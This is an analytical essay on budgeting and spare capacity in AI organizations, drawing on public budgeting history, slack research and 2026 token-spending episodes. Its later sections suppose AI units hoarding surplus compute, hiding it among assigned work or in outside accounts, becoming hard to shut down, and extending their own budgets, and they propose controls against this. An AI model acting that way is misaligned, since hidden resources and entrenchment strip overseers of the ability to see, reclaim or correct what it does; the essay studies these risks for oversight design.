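Under a scheme like Karma, where units earn credits by lending GPUs, a unit could save its credits for months. This leaves no GPUs idle, but it lets the unit crowd out others when it spends the credits. Shneidman and colleagues list related problems with artificial currencies: heavy users run out, hoarders reduce the supply available to others, and starting credits for new users cause inflation.

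Mirage and its sister system, Bellagio, limited savings with a tax. Every four hours, each account lost 5% of its balance above a baseline, and the proceeds went back to all accounts according to fixed shares. At that rate, an excess balance halves in a little over two days if the account receives no income. AuYoung and colleagues wanted to reward users who held back at busy times, but only for a limited period.

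Expiry and caps are the main alternatives. Suppose a unit earns 10 credits a day and saves them all for 30 days:

| Rule | Balance after 30 days | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 300 | The unit can crowd out others in one burst |
| Credits expire after 7 days | 70 | It spends old credits on work of little value |
| Cap of 100 credits | 100 | It stops lending GPUs once it reaches the cap |
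| Tax of 10% a day on the whole balance | 96 | It spends somewhat earlier than it should |

The tax seems best for ordinary variation in need, because it never makes a credit suddenly worthless. A credit saved for a week keeps 48% of its value. But this unit could never save 300 credits for one large job, so it would need a separate grant. Sutherland's yen prevented accumulation more simply, since users could never hold more than their allotment, but users who gave up time they didn't need gained nothing extra to spend later.

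A limit on credits matters most if the sponsor has promised a fixed price. If 25 units each hold 300 credits and a GPU costs one credit a day, they can claim 7,500 GPU-days from a pool that supplies 2,500 a day. A rush to spend those credits would look like a shortage, and the sponsor might buy more GPUs to honor them. If the price floated, the same rush would raise it and reduce what each credit buys.

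## Zero-based budgets, performance budgets and spending deadlines

Few organizations auction their resources. Most start from what each department received last year and argue about the changes, a method called incremental budgeting. According to *Streamlining Zero-base Budgeting Will Benefit Decisionmaking* (1979), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, managers who budget this way adjust each program's money for inflation, new laws and new projects. They seldom examine the rest, called the base.

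### Last year's budget as the base

Incremental budgeting takes little effort and lets a department plan ahead, but budgets rise when work is added and don't fall when work ends. Suppose an AI unit runs ten projects that cost $10,000 each. Every year two projects end and two begin. The sponsor adds $20,000 for the new projects, and nobody subtracts $20,000 for the finished ones. After five years the unit has a budget of $200,000 for work that still costs $100,000, although every request was honest. Holdings grew in the same way in the earlier model of repeated margins, when units added a margin to their current holdings and bought resources faster than they returned them.

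The ratchet also gives units a reason to waste money. Suppose a unit has $140,000, needs only $100,000 this year and might need $140,000 next year. If it returns $40,000, its new base is $100,000 and it will have to argue for the other $40,000 next year. It can keep its base by spending the money on anything. A sponsor could promise not to cut the budgets of units that return money, but this works only if units believe the promise, and a sponsor that is short of money will want to break it.

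### Decision packages and ranking

Zero-based budgeting is meant to remove the base by making every activity compete for money again. GAO sets out the textbook procedure:

1. The organization identifies the activities that need money, called decision units.
2. The manager of each unit writes several decision packages. These explain the activity's goal, other ways of doing it, what would happen without it, and what it would achieve at different levels of spending. The lowest level is usually below current spending.
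3. Managers rank their packages by importance, and each higher level merges the rankings it receives.
4. The top level produces a final ranking and funds packages in order until the money runs out.

Suppose a sponsor has $240,000. Last year it spent the same amount on intrusion monitoring ($90,000), software testing ($120,000) and a translation service ($30,000). This year's ranking is:

| Rank | Package | Cost | Running total |
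|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitoring, minimum level | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| 2 | Testing, minimum level | $80,000 | $140,000 |
| 3 | Monitoring, up to current level | $30,000 | $170,000 |
| 4 | Testing, up to current level | $40,000 | $210,000 |
| 5 | New documentation service | $30,000 | $240,000 |
| 6 | Translation service | $30,000 | $270,000 |

The sponsor funds the first five packages and closes the translation service. Under incremental budgeting, translation would probably have continued, and the documentation service would have needed another $30,000.

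A unit can manipulate its ranking. If it knows that the sponsor would never give up intrusion monitoring, it can rank monitoring last and its least useful project first. A sponsor that follows the ranking then has to fund everything to keep monitoring. To prevent this, the sponsor must know enough about the work to change the order.

### Zero-based budgeting in practice

Peter Pyhrr, a young manager at Texas Instruments, led the company's use of zero-based budgeting in its 1970 budget. D Magazine calls this a success but gives no figures. Jimmy Carter, about to become governor of Georgia, read an article by Pyhrr about the method and hired him to do the same for the state.

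Georgia's managers wrote 10,000 decision packages. In an article reproduced by the American Presidency Project, Carter claimed that anyone could now study what the state was accomplishing at its lowest levels. But the Sun Journal cites testimony from 1977 that his success was overstated. AccessWDUN reports that the system worked for a few years. Decades later, the state budget again contained entries such as $45.7 million of education contracts, with no list of what they paid for. Georgia's revenue had grown quickly for much of that time, so officials could pay for new programs without examining old ones, as Cyert and March would have expected.

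As president, Carter extended the method to the federal government. In his *Memorandum for the Heads of Executive Departments and Agencies on Zero-Base Budgeting* (1977), he gave Georgia's success as the reason. Agencies had about six months to prepare. By the end of the first budget year they had written about 25,000 packages and sent 10,000 of them to the White House budget office, according to GAO's *Performance Budgeting* (1997).

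Much of this was only paperwork. Many agencies set their minimum level at an arbitrary percentage of current spending, generally between 75% and 90%. An agency that picked 80% in effect reviewed a fifth of its budget and treated the rest as a base. One study of several agencies found that fewer than half of the packages it examined contained figures on accomplishments, workload or unit costs. Another estimated that paperwork rose by an average of 229%. Agencies even had to rank spending they could not change, such as interest on the national debt, which the Treasury saw little use in ranking.

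*An Evaluation of the Initial Year of Zero-Base Budgeting in the Federal Government* found that agencies shifted resources to higher-priority activities but didn't save significant amounts, which it says was not the aim. Agencies set those priorities themselves, so the shift doesn't prove that the money achieved more in its new uses. The next administration dropped the system in August 1981, but a requirement to show what a program would do at three levels of funding lasted until 1994. That requirement is probably the part most worth copying, because it shows a sponsor what a program would stop doing if its budget were cut.

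GAO found that the companies and public organizations it studied generally assumed a base of essential activities and reviewed only what was above it, rather than starting from zero.

The best-known recent user of zero-based budgeting is the investment firm 3G Capital, which controlled Heinz and merged it with Kraft in 2015. According to an interview with Pyhrr reprinted by Perishable Pundit, 3G's companies used the technique to cut costs including jobs, corporate jets and color photocopies. In 2019 Kraft Heinz wrote down the value of its brands and other assets by about $15 billion. Critics argued that the company had cut too deeply to keep its brands strong, but shoppers were also turning away from packaged food, and zero-based budgeting was only one of 3G's methods.

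McKinsey, which advises companies on cutting costs, says in *The return of zero-base budgeting* that the modern version adds monthly monitoring to the annual review. *Another Look at Zero-Based Budgeting* (2018) cites McKinsey research on cost cutting in general, which found that only 26% of companies sustained their cost reductions for four years.

### Budgets that follow results

Performance budgeting links a budget to the results the sponsor expects from it. The US government has tried this repeatedly since 1950, and GAO reports a consensus that every attempt up to the 1990s failed to shift attention from what the government buys to what its programs achieve. One difficulty was finding measurable goals. For example, when President Nixon asked agencies for objectives in 1973, their proposals included "the abolition of crime in society".

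The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 required agencies to set goals, measure their performance and report on it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Performance Management and Budgeting in the Federal Government* explains. In 2002 the George W. Bush administration added the Program Assessment Rating Tool, a questionnaire that scored each federal program out of 100. The political scientists John Gilmour and David Lewis compared early scores with the president's budget proposals. Programs with higher scores tended to do better in the proposals, but the effect was modest, and politics mattered too. Congress, not the president, decides the final amounts.

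Other rich countries have been similarly cautious. A 2007 review by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, found that governments commonly used performance information in budget discussions but seldom let it determine how much money to give. The exceptions were mostly in areas such as hospitals and universities, where a government can pay for each treatment or student.

One good reason for this caution is that a low score may mean either that a program wastes its money or that it has too little. Another is that a sponsor can't infer from a high average what more money would achieve. Suppose unit A completes ten tasks per GPU and unit B completes six, but another GPU would add two tasks at A and five at B. A sponsor that allocates by average output would give the GPU to A and get three fewer tasks than if it had chosen B.

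An AI organization could do better here than a government because it can make temporary random cuts, like those suggested earlier, and measure how units' work responds. Such cuts would be hard to try with pensions. The organization still needs a good measure of the work. GAO distinguishes outputs, such as the number of checks an office processes, from outcomes, which compare results with a program's purpose. For a testing unit, an output is the number of tests it runs, and an outcome is a fall in the number of faults that reach customers. If the budget depended on outputs, the unit could double its score by splitting each test in two.

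### Money that expires

Many budgets expire on a fixed date, and the holder loses whatever is left. An office that doesn't know what it will need sensibly keeps some money in reserve during the year. If the need doesn't arise, the office has to spend the reserve quickly or lose it. This incentive to spend exists even if the sponsor would not cut the next budget, and the ratchet makes it stronger.

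Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, tested this with US federal contracts. Spending in the last week of the fiscal year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, so that week accounted for almost 9% of annual spending. If spending had been even, it would have accounted for less than 2%.

A surge alone doesn't prove waste, since some purchases have to wait until an agency knows how much it can afford. Liebman and Mahoney therefore compared official quality ratings of large information technology projects. In an earlier version of the study, projects from the last week were 2.2 to 5.6 times as likely as others to receive a rating below the middle of the scale. The rush may have lowered quality by leaving too little time for planning or by funding projects that were never worth having.

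The Department of Justice could keep some unused money and spend it on technology in later years. Its technology spending rose only slightly at the end of the year, and its one major project from the last week was rated well above average. A single project is very little evidence about quality. The small rise in spending is more informative, but it comes from one department, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

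AI units could make the problem worse because they can spend quickly. A government office needs weeks to write a contract, but an agent with a monthly token allowance could use what is left in the last few minutes by launching hundreds of subagents. Current agents would probably do this only if training or instructions gave them a reason to. Letting units carry over their unspent budget removes the deadline, but it also lets them build up large balances. A sponsor could limit these balances with a cap or a gradual tax, as is done with credits in computing markets. The sponsor must also not subtract the carried-over amount from the next grant, because the unit would then gain nothing by saving.

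### When companies rewarded token use

In 2026 several companies saw the effects of treating consumption as an achievement. Mint reports that managers and investors had taken heavy spending on AI as a sign of innovation. Companies displayed employees' AI use on internal leaderboards, and Meta gave its top users titles such as "Token Legend". Technology workers called this heavy use "tokenmaxxing".

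Human employees drove much of this. They chose the tools, started the agents and collected the titles, so it is not evidence that AI agents seek large budgets. Mint reports that token use also rose because employees were moving to reasoning models and agents, which use far more tokens than a chat, and because some agents started others. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the increase came from the leaderboards and how much from useful new work.

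A few companies spent large sums on AI. In April Uber said that it had spent its annual AI budget in four months. Ramp, the spending-control company discussed earlier, found that its clients' total AI spending had risen 13-fold in a year. The 1% of clients that spent the most per employee paid about $7,450 per employee each month, while the median client paid $11. *‘You just hired a million bad employees’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an unnamed company whose monthly bill from Anthropic was about to pass $1 million in July, up from $20,000 in December. The company was adding alerts and planning limits on who could use the most expensive models, though it did not want people to use AI less.

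Meta and Amazon scrapped their leaderboards. Uber limited each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month for each coding tool, so an employee with three tools could spend $4,500. A cap prevents the largest bills but gives no information about which uses are worthwhile. If unused money expires at the end of the month, a monthly cap also creates a spending deadline.

At Domino Data Lab, a software company, the security chief and finance chief split an annual budget into monthly allowances for each employee, based on how much value they expected that person to add, according to IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills*. Employees could approve more for themselves. Self-approval might work with people who expect to explain their spending to a colleague, but it would be a poor rule for AI units, since the agent in Ramp's experiment nearly always extended its own budget when that was the default.

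IT Brew also reports that companies' spending on AI has recently slowed while their token use has kept growing. Ramp's economist attributes this mostly to falling prices, so the slowdown is weak evidence that the new limits have reduced waste.

### Cheap justifications and costly checks

AI units could take over the work of writing justifications, which helped make zero-based budgeting fail in the 1970s. Every week, for a few cents, an agent can describe an activity, price three levels of service and suggest alternatives. But it can write a persuasive case for a useless activity just as cheaply. When managers had to write packages by hand, the effort discouraged some requests. Once justifications cost almost nothing, the process is limited by the sponsor's ability to check them.

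Suppose 25 units each submit 40 packages a week, and each package costs five cents to write. All 1,000 cost $50. If a person needs 15 minutes to check each one, checking them all takes 250 hours, a week's work for more than six full-time reviewers. A sponsor with 20 hours a week can check only 80 packages, or 8%.

Random checks can still discourage exaggeration if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a false claim gains a unit $1,000 of compute, and a unit that is caught loses that gain and pays a penalty. If the sponsor checks 8% of packages, the penalty has to exceed $11,500 to deter the claim. This assumes the unit weighs a possible penalty against a likely gain. The penalty would not deter an agent that ignores possible losses, or a subagent that will no longer exist when the penalty arrives.

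Other agents could do some of the checking, but that also costs money. A Booz Allen Hamilton executive told IT Brew that some customers spend more on agents that watch other agents, and on storing the resulting data, than on the original application. Agents that review requests can also be swayed, as Ramp's controllers were.

A sponsor can reduce the work by asking for claims that a program can verify from records, such as "three other units used these test results last week" rather than "these tests are strategically important." If a pause would do no lasting harm, the sponsor can also test some claims by suspending an activity for two weeks to see whether anyone needs it. This would suit a translation service but not intrusion monitoring, which may appear useless until there is an attack.

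*Zero‐Base Budgeting Redux in Georgia* (Lauth, 2014) describes how the state brought back zero-based budgeting in 2012 after about three decades. This time the law limits the number of reviews. According to the Georgia Office of Planning and Budget, officials choose some programs each year and must match their number to the staff available to prepare and analyze the budgets. The sponsor with 20 hours a week could do the same. Working through all 1,000 packages would take about 12 weeks, so each activity would keep its budget for about that long before the sponsor reviewed it again.

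## Spare resources as a source of resilience, new work and independence

Budget reviews, prices and quotas can remove a surplus, but they can also remove too much. Spare capacity shortens queues, covers for parts that fail, and lets people try ideas that nobody has approved yet. This last benefit carries a risk, because a unit that doesn't need approval can also use resources on bad ideas.

### Waiting for a busy server

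Suppose that jobs arrive at random at a single server, take unpredictable amounts of time, and start in the order they arrive. In the standard model of such a queue, a server that is busy a fraction u of the time keeps each job waiting for an average of

u / (1 − u)

times the average length of a job. If jobs take an hour, the average wait is 4 hours when the server is busy 80% of the time and 19 hours when it is busy 95% of the time. A sponsor that fills most of the idle time gets 19% more work from the server but makes each job wait almost five times as long.

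This affects large clusters much less. If 25 servers share one queue, a job waits only when all 25 are busy, and at 95% use the average wait is about 0.6 of a job's length. The case for idle time is therefore strongest where one machine or person does work nobody else can do. In an AI organization, that may be the person who approves the agents' work. If a decision takes ten minutes on average, agents wait over three hours for a reviewer who is busy 95% of the time, compared with 40 minutes for one who is busy 80% of the time.

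Teams that are short of time can also stay short of it, because they deal with whatever is most urgent and keep postponing the repairs that would prevent the next emergency. strategy+business' *Cut Your Company's Fat but Keep Some Slack* describes how Microsoft shipped Windows 2000 with 28,000 known bugs. The team had already missed its deadline, so it released the software and immediately started on a patch.

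### Duplicate units and what they protect against

The political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in government in a 1969 article. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes a passage in which he relies on the mathematician John von Neumann's result that a system with enough spares can be much more reliable than any of its parts. Each added spare multiplies the reliability. If an AI unit fails at one job in ten and failures are independent, two units both fail at one job in 100, and three all fail at one in 1,000.

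Acquisition Talk contrasts this with a process in which every step has to work. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, the process succeeds only 36.6% of the time. Duplicating every step would raise the success rate to 99% but about double the cost.

Landau also thought duplicates helped an organization find its mistakes. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he wrote that an organization with only the minimum number of parts could not detect error. The blog gives the example of rocket launches. The US Defense Department paid an average of over $400 million per launch before SpaceX offered launches for under $100 million. A second supplier can reveal the costs that a bureau in Niskanen's model keeps to itself, so some duplication may reduce slack elsewhere.

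Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, went further and attacked efficiency as a goal. They describe how Chrysler eliminated its parts inventory, after which a strike idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike. They propose that independent experts work out which failures could bring down a whole program, and that managers add spares only at those points. This is why a Boeing 747 has three inertial navigation systems.

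Spares also help less when they fail together. *Redundancy Killers* (1998), an engineering paper, warns that one failure can cause another, or that an outside event can disable both parts. Copies of one model could easily share a weakness. If a certain kind of instruction misleads every copy, and 3% of jobs contain it, at least 3% of jobs will fail however many copies the organization runs. A different model or an ordinary program would be a better spare.

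People may also make less effort when they know someone else is checking. *Redundancy and Reliability* uses a mathematical model to show that this can make a system with more redundancy less reliable. For example, one reviewer working alone might miss 10% of faults, while two who count on each other might each miss 40% and together miss 16%. AI reviewers would behave like this only if their training or instructions gave them a reason to save effort. Downer (2009) argues more generally in *When failure is an option* that ambiguities in regulators' reasoning about redundancy in aviation lead to imperfect predictions.

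A spare also has to be free when someone needs it. Blanken and Lepore, in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, distinguish "true redundancy" from "expanded capacity". A spare GPU running extra experiments adds capacity, but it covers a failure only if software can interrupt those experiments. Brooker (2019) points out on his engineering blog that cost-cutting can remove the capacity needed to handle failures. Engineers also have to keep testing the switch to a spare machine, which may perform differently because it starts with empty caches. He estimates that dealing with such problems typically takes at least as much investment as building the redundant system, so idle hardware is only part of what a reserve requires.

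### Slack, innovation and performance

Organizations can use slack to run experiments with uncertain results. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *If You Cut Employees Some Slack, Will They Innovate?*, 3M credits the Post-it Note to its 1948 decision to let employees spend 15% of their paid time on side projects, and Google credits Gmail to a similar 20% rule. These are famous successes, so they are poor evidence about the average side project. Few companies have kept such programs for long.

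Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, studied 264 departments of two multinational companies and found an inverted U, with the most innovation at intermediate levels of slack. Departments with too little slack avoid any experiment that might fail, while those with too much become complacent and lose discipline over their projects. In *What is the optimum amount of organizational slack?* (1997), they argued that managers should ask how much slack is best rather than whether slack is good. But their survey data came from only two companies, so the best amount could be quite different elsewhere.

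Other research describes what people use slack for but can't show that slack works. Whittle and Reed (2004), in *Transforming DoD Organizations Through the Identification and Utilization of Creative Capacity*, asked 12 large firms how they used spare staff. The study included only firms that already had a reputation for innovation and had not suffered from it, which left out any firm where spare staff achieved nothing.

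For *Informal Slack in Organisations*, McDonald (2012) conducted about 30 interviews at six British companies, asking what people would do first to encourage innovation. The most common answer was to provide more time, often with no specific output attached. But free time is hard to protect. One drinks company's full-time innovation manager was still trying to get rid of duties from his old job two years after his appointment. An AI unit that uses its whole allowance on the current task would also use an allowance for new ideas on that task, unless the sponsor kept the two separate.

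The meta-analysis *Slack Resources and Firm Performance* by Daniel and colleagues found that firms with more slack tend to perform better, but successful firms can also afford more slack. If slack takes time to pay off, this year's performance should be more strongly related to last year's slack than to this year's. Daniel and colleagues expected this pattern but did not find it for recoverable or potential slack. Its absence removes one reason to think that slack comes before success, but doesn't prove that success comes first.

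*How Competitive Action Mediates the Resource Slack–Performance Relationship*, a later meta-analysis by Carnes, Xu and colleagues, calls the evidence mixed and proposes that the effect of slack depends on how firms use it to compete. *Organizational slack*, a study of 529 Taiwanese technology companies from 1997 to 2005, found a U-shaped relationship between slack and performance, in which companies with intermediate slack performed worst. It didn't measure innovation, so it doesn't directly contradict Nohria and Gulati, but it makes it unlikely that one level of slack is best for all organizations.

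The Covid-19 pandemic provides a better test, because no firm's slack caused it. *Exploring the role of organizational slack in the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) followed publicly traded US manufacturers over 12 quarters. The pandemic hurt their performance, but less so at firms with more slack, as Cyert and March's theory predicts. However, those firms may also have been better managed to begin with. *Responding to unexpected crises* found that whether entrepreneurial firms could turn the pandemic into an opportunity depended on the entrepreneur's attitude as well as on slack. Likewise, an AI unit with no instructions or training for using idle GPUs would get little help from them in an emergency.

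### Hidden budgets and policy drift

The freedom that lets a unit experiment can also let it pursue aims its sponsor doesn't share. Khalil, Kim and Lawarrée (2013), in *Contracts Offered by Bureaucrats*, model this with a funding authority, an official and a contractor. Only the contractor knows whether the work is cheap or expensive to do. The authority can't observe the output, so it gives the official a fixed budget. The official then decides how much work to order in each case and what to pay for it, and maximizes

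expected output + k × expected unspent budget

The official can hide unspent money from the authority and use it for other purposes, which Khalil and colleagues call policy drift. The constant k, between 0 and 1, measures how much the official values policy drift. Policy drift need not involve theft. For example, the money might pay for research at a college that is supposed to concentrate on teaching.

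In one of their numerical examples, the budget is 3.33 and the work is equally likely to be cheap or expensive. Their formulas give these results for the two extreme officials, with output and money in the same units:

| | Output if cheap | Output if expensive | Average output | Unspent if expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official cares only about output (k = 0) | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 0 |
| Official values unspent money equally (k = 1) | 7.5 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 1.7 |

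The first official orders the same amount of work in both cases and spends the whole budget. The second orders much less when the work is expensive, pays the contractor 1.6 and keeps the rest. An orchestrating agent with a fixed allocation could act like the second official by giving its subagents less work and keeping the unused tokens. The authority sees neither the output nor the payment, so it can't use either to tell which kind of official it has.

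The authority responds by keeping the budget tight, so the official can't afford to order as much as he or she would like. In the numerical examples, officials who value unspent money more get the same budget or a smaller one. Tight budgets limit policy drift but also reduce output.

The authority can also pay for closer control over how the official spends the money, which lets it safely grant a larger budget. The official ends up better off despite the supervision when the contractor's possible costs are close together, because the official had little unspent money to lose. An AI unit might similarly gain a larger allocation by accepting closer monitoring.

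Khalil and colleagues also cite a 2005 audit that found the US Defense Department had "parked" $2 billion left over from 2004 in a special account for information technology, apparently to hide it from Congress and spend it later.

Requiring officials to return unspent money doesn't fully solve the problem, because they can spend it before the deadline. In *Use It or Lose It* (2019), Khalil and colleagues describe this rule as a complement to an official's motivation. A sponsor therefore shouldn't expect the rule to make up for a unit's wrong aims.

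### What would have to go wrong

A large surplus would not by itself put an AI organization beyond human direction. The official in the model has separate aims, and the experiments described earlier give little evidence that current agents want resources for themselves. Even if a unit had such aims, three further conditions would have to hold:

- **The unit can use the surplus without approval.** Forty spare GPUs that run only jobs from an approved queue give a unit little independence. Forty that run any program the unit writes give it much more.
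- **Records don't reveal the surplus.** The unit might keep it in an outside account, or hide it among machines that appear to be doing assigned work.
- **The sponsor can't take the surplus back, or depends on the unit too much to try.** The sponsor may lack the passwords, or the unit may run a service that the organization can't do without for a day.

These conditions extend a model of human officials to AI units. They are not findings about AI organizations, and no one knows how often such organizations meet all three.

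A sponsor can depend on a unit that has no surplus, and spare capacity in other units makes it easier to shut that unit down. Suppose ten interchangeable units each have one server with its own queue and are busy 80% of the time. If the sponsor suspends one and divides its work among the others, they will be busy 89% of the time, and the average wait will double from four times the length of an average job to eight times. If all ten had been busy 90% of the time, the remaining nine would have no idle time left, and their queues would keep growing. Removing slack everywhere could therefore leave humans with less control, because they could no longer suspend a unit without creating a growing backlog in the others.

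One objection to worrying about surplus is that idle capacity is easy to control if a ledger shows it. The organization still wastes money, but a person can see the idle GPUs and reassign them. The model of Khalil and colleagues supports this objection, because policy drift in their model depends on secrecy. If the authority could see the official's contracts, it would know how much money was left and could easily prevent its misuse. An AI organization can also record far more of what its units do than a ministry can.

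The objection seems right about idle capacity that the sponsor can withdraw. It doesn't cover capacity in use, since a ledger that lists 140 GPUs as busy may not show that 40 of them are doing work nobody asked for. Someone also has to read the ledger and be able to act on it. Auditors could find the account that held the Defense Department's $2 billion, yet officials apparently still thought it worth putting the money there.

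A sponsor could test its control over a unit's surplus by occasionally withdrawing a tenth of the unit's allocation without warning and timing how long this takes. The surplus is recoverable if the sponsor gets the GPUs back within minutes and important work continues, but it is less recoverable than it appears in the ledger if managers spend three weeks arguing for an exception.

### Reserves held by units, an AI coordinator or humans

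An organization that wants a reserve must also decide who holds it. The main options differ in how quickly a unit can use the reserve and how easily humans can see it and get it back:

| Holder | Speed | Visibility to humans | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit | Immediate | Low, because humans must check each unit's holdings against its needs | Low, because the unit can fill the reserve with work or argue for keeping it |
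| AI coordinator | Seconds or minutes | High for the total, lower for the reasons behind each grant | High if humans can overrule the coordinator |
| Humans | Minutes to months | High | High, because units get nothing until humans release it |

A unit's own reserve is useful in emergencies that end before anyone could transfer GPUs to it. But separate reserves add up to far more than a shared one. A sponsor can make them safer by approving and capping them. The US Justice Department, for example, could carry over unused technology money up to a cap of 4% of annual revenue, according to Chicago Booth.

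An AI coordinator can manage the smaller shared reserve almost as quickly. But like the official in the model, it then has discretion over everything the organization hasn't spent, and a fault in it could affect every unit at once. If it were scored only on how fast units finish their work, it would also release too much of the reserve, like Miller and Moe's high-demand committee.

Reserves under human control are the slowest to use. The US Defense Department manages about $700 billion a year on plans it made at least two years earlier, and it often needs approval from Congress to move the money, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Changing Current “Use It or Lose It” Policy*. The foundation wants looser rules, but the delay also gives Congress a chance to refuse. In an AI organization, a person who takes an hour to answer a request for reserves can't help with a surge in demand that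 lasts ten minutes.

Humans can avoid much of this delay by approving small, short loans in advance. For example, they could let a simple program lend any unit up to 20 GPUs for an hour, after which the GPUs return to the reserve unless a person extends the loan. Only larger or longer loans, which could become a lasting surplus, would then have to wait for human approval.

*Ending Wasteful Year-End Spending* (Siemroth, 2023) supports focusing audits on large amounts. In its model, a sponsor that can't observe a unit's needs usually does best by auditing only spending above a certain size and letting the unit carry over at least some of its unused money. The lending program would have to apply such a threshold to the total that a unit and its subagents borrow over a day or a week, since the unit could otherwise split one large loan into many small ones.
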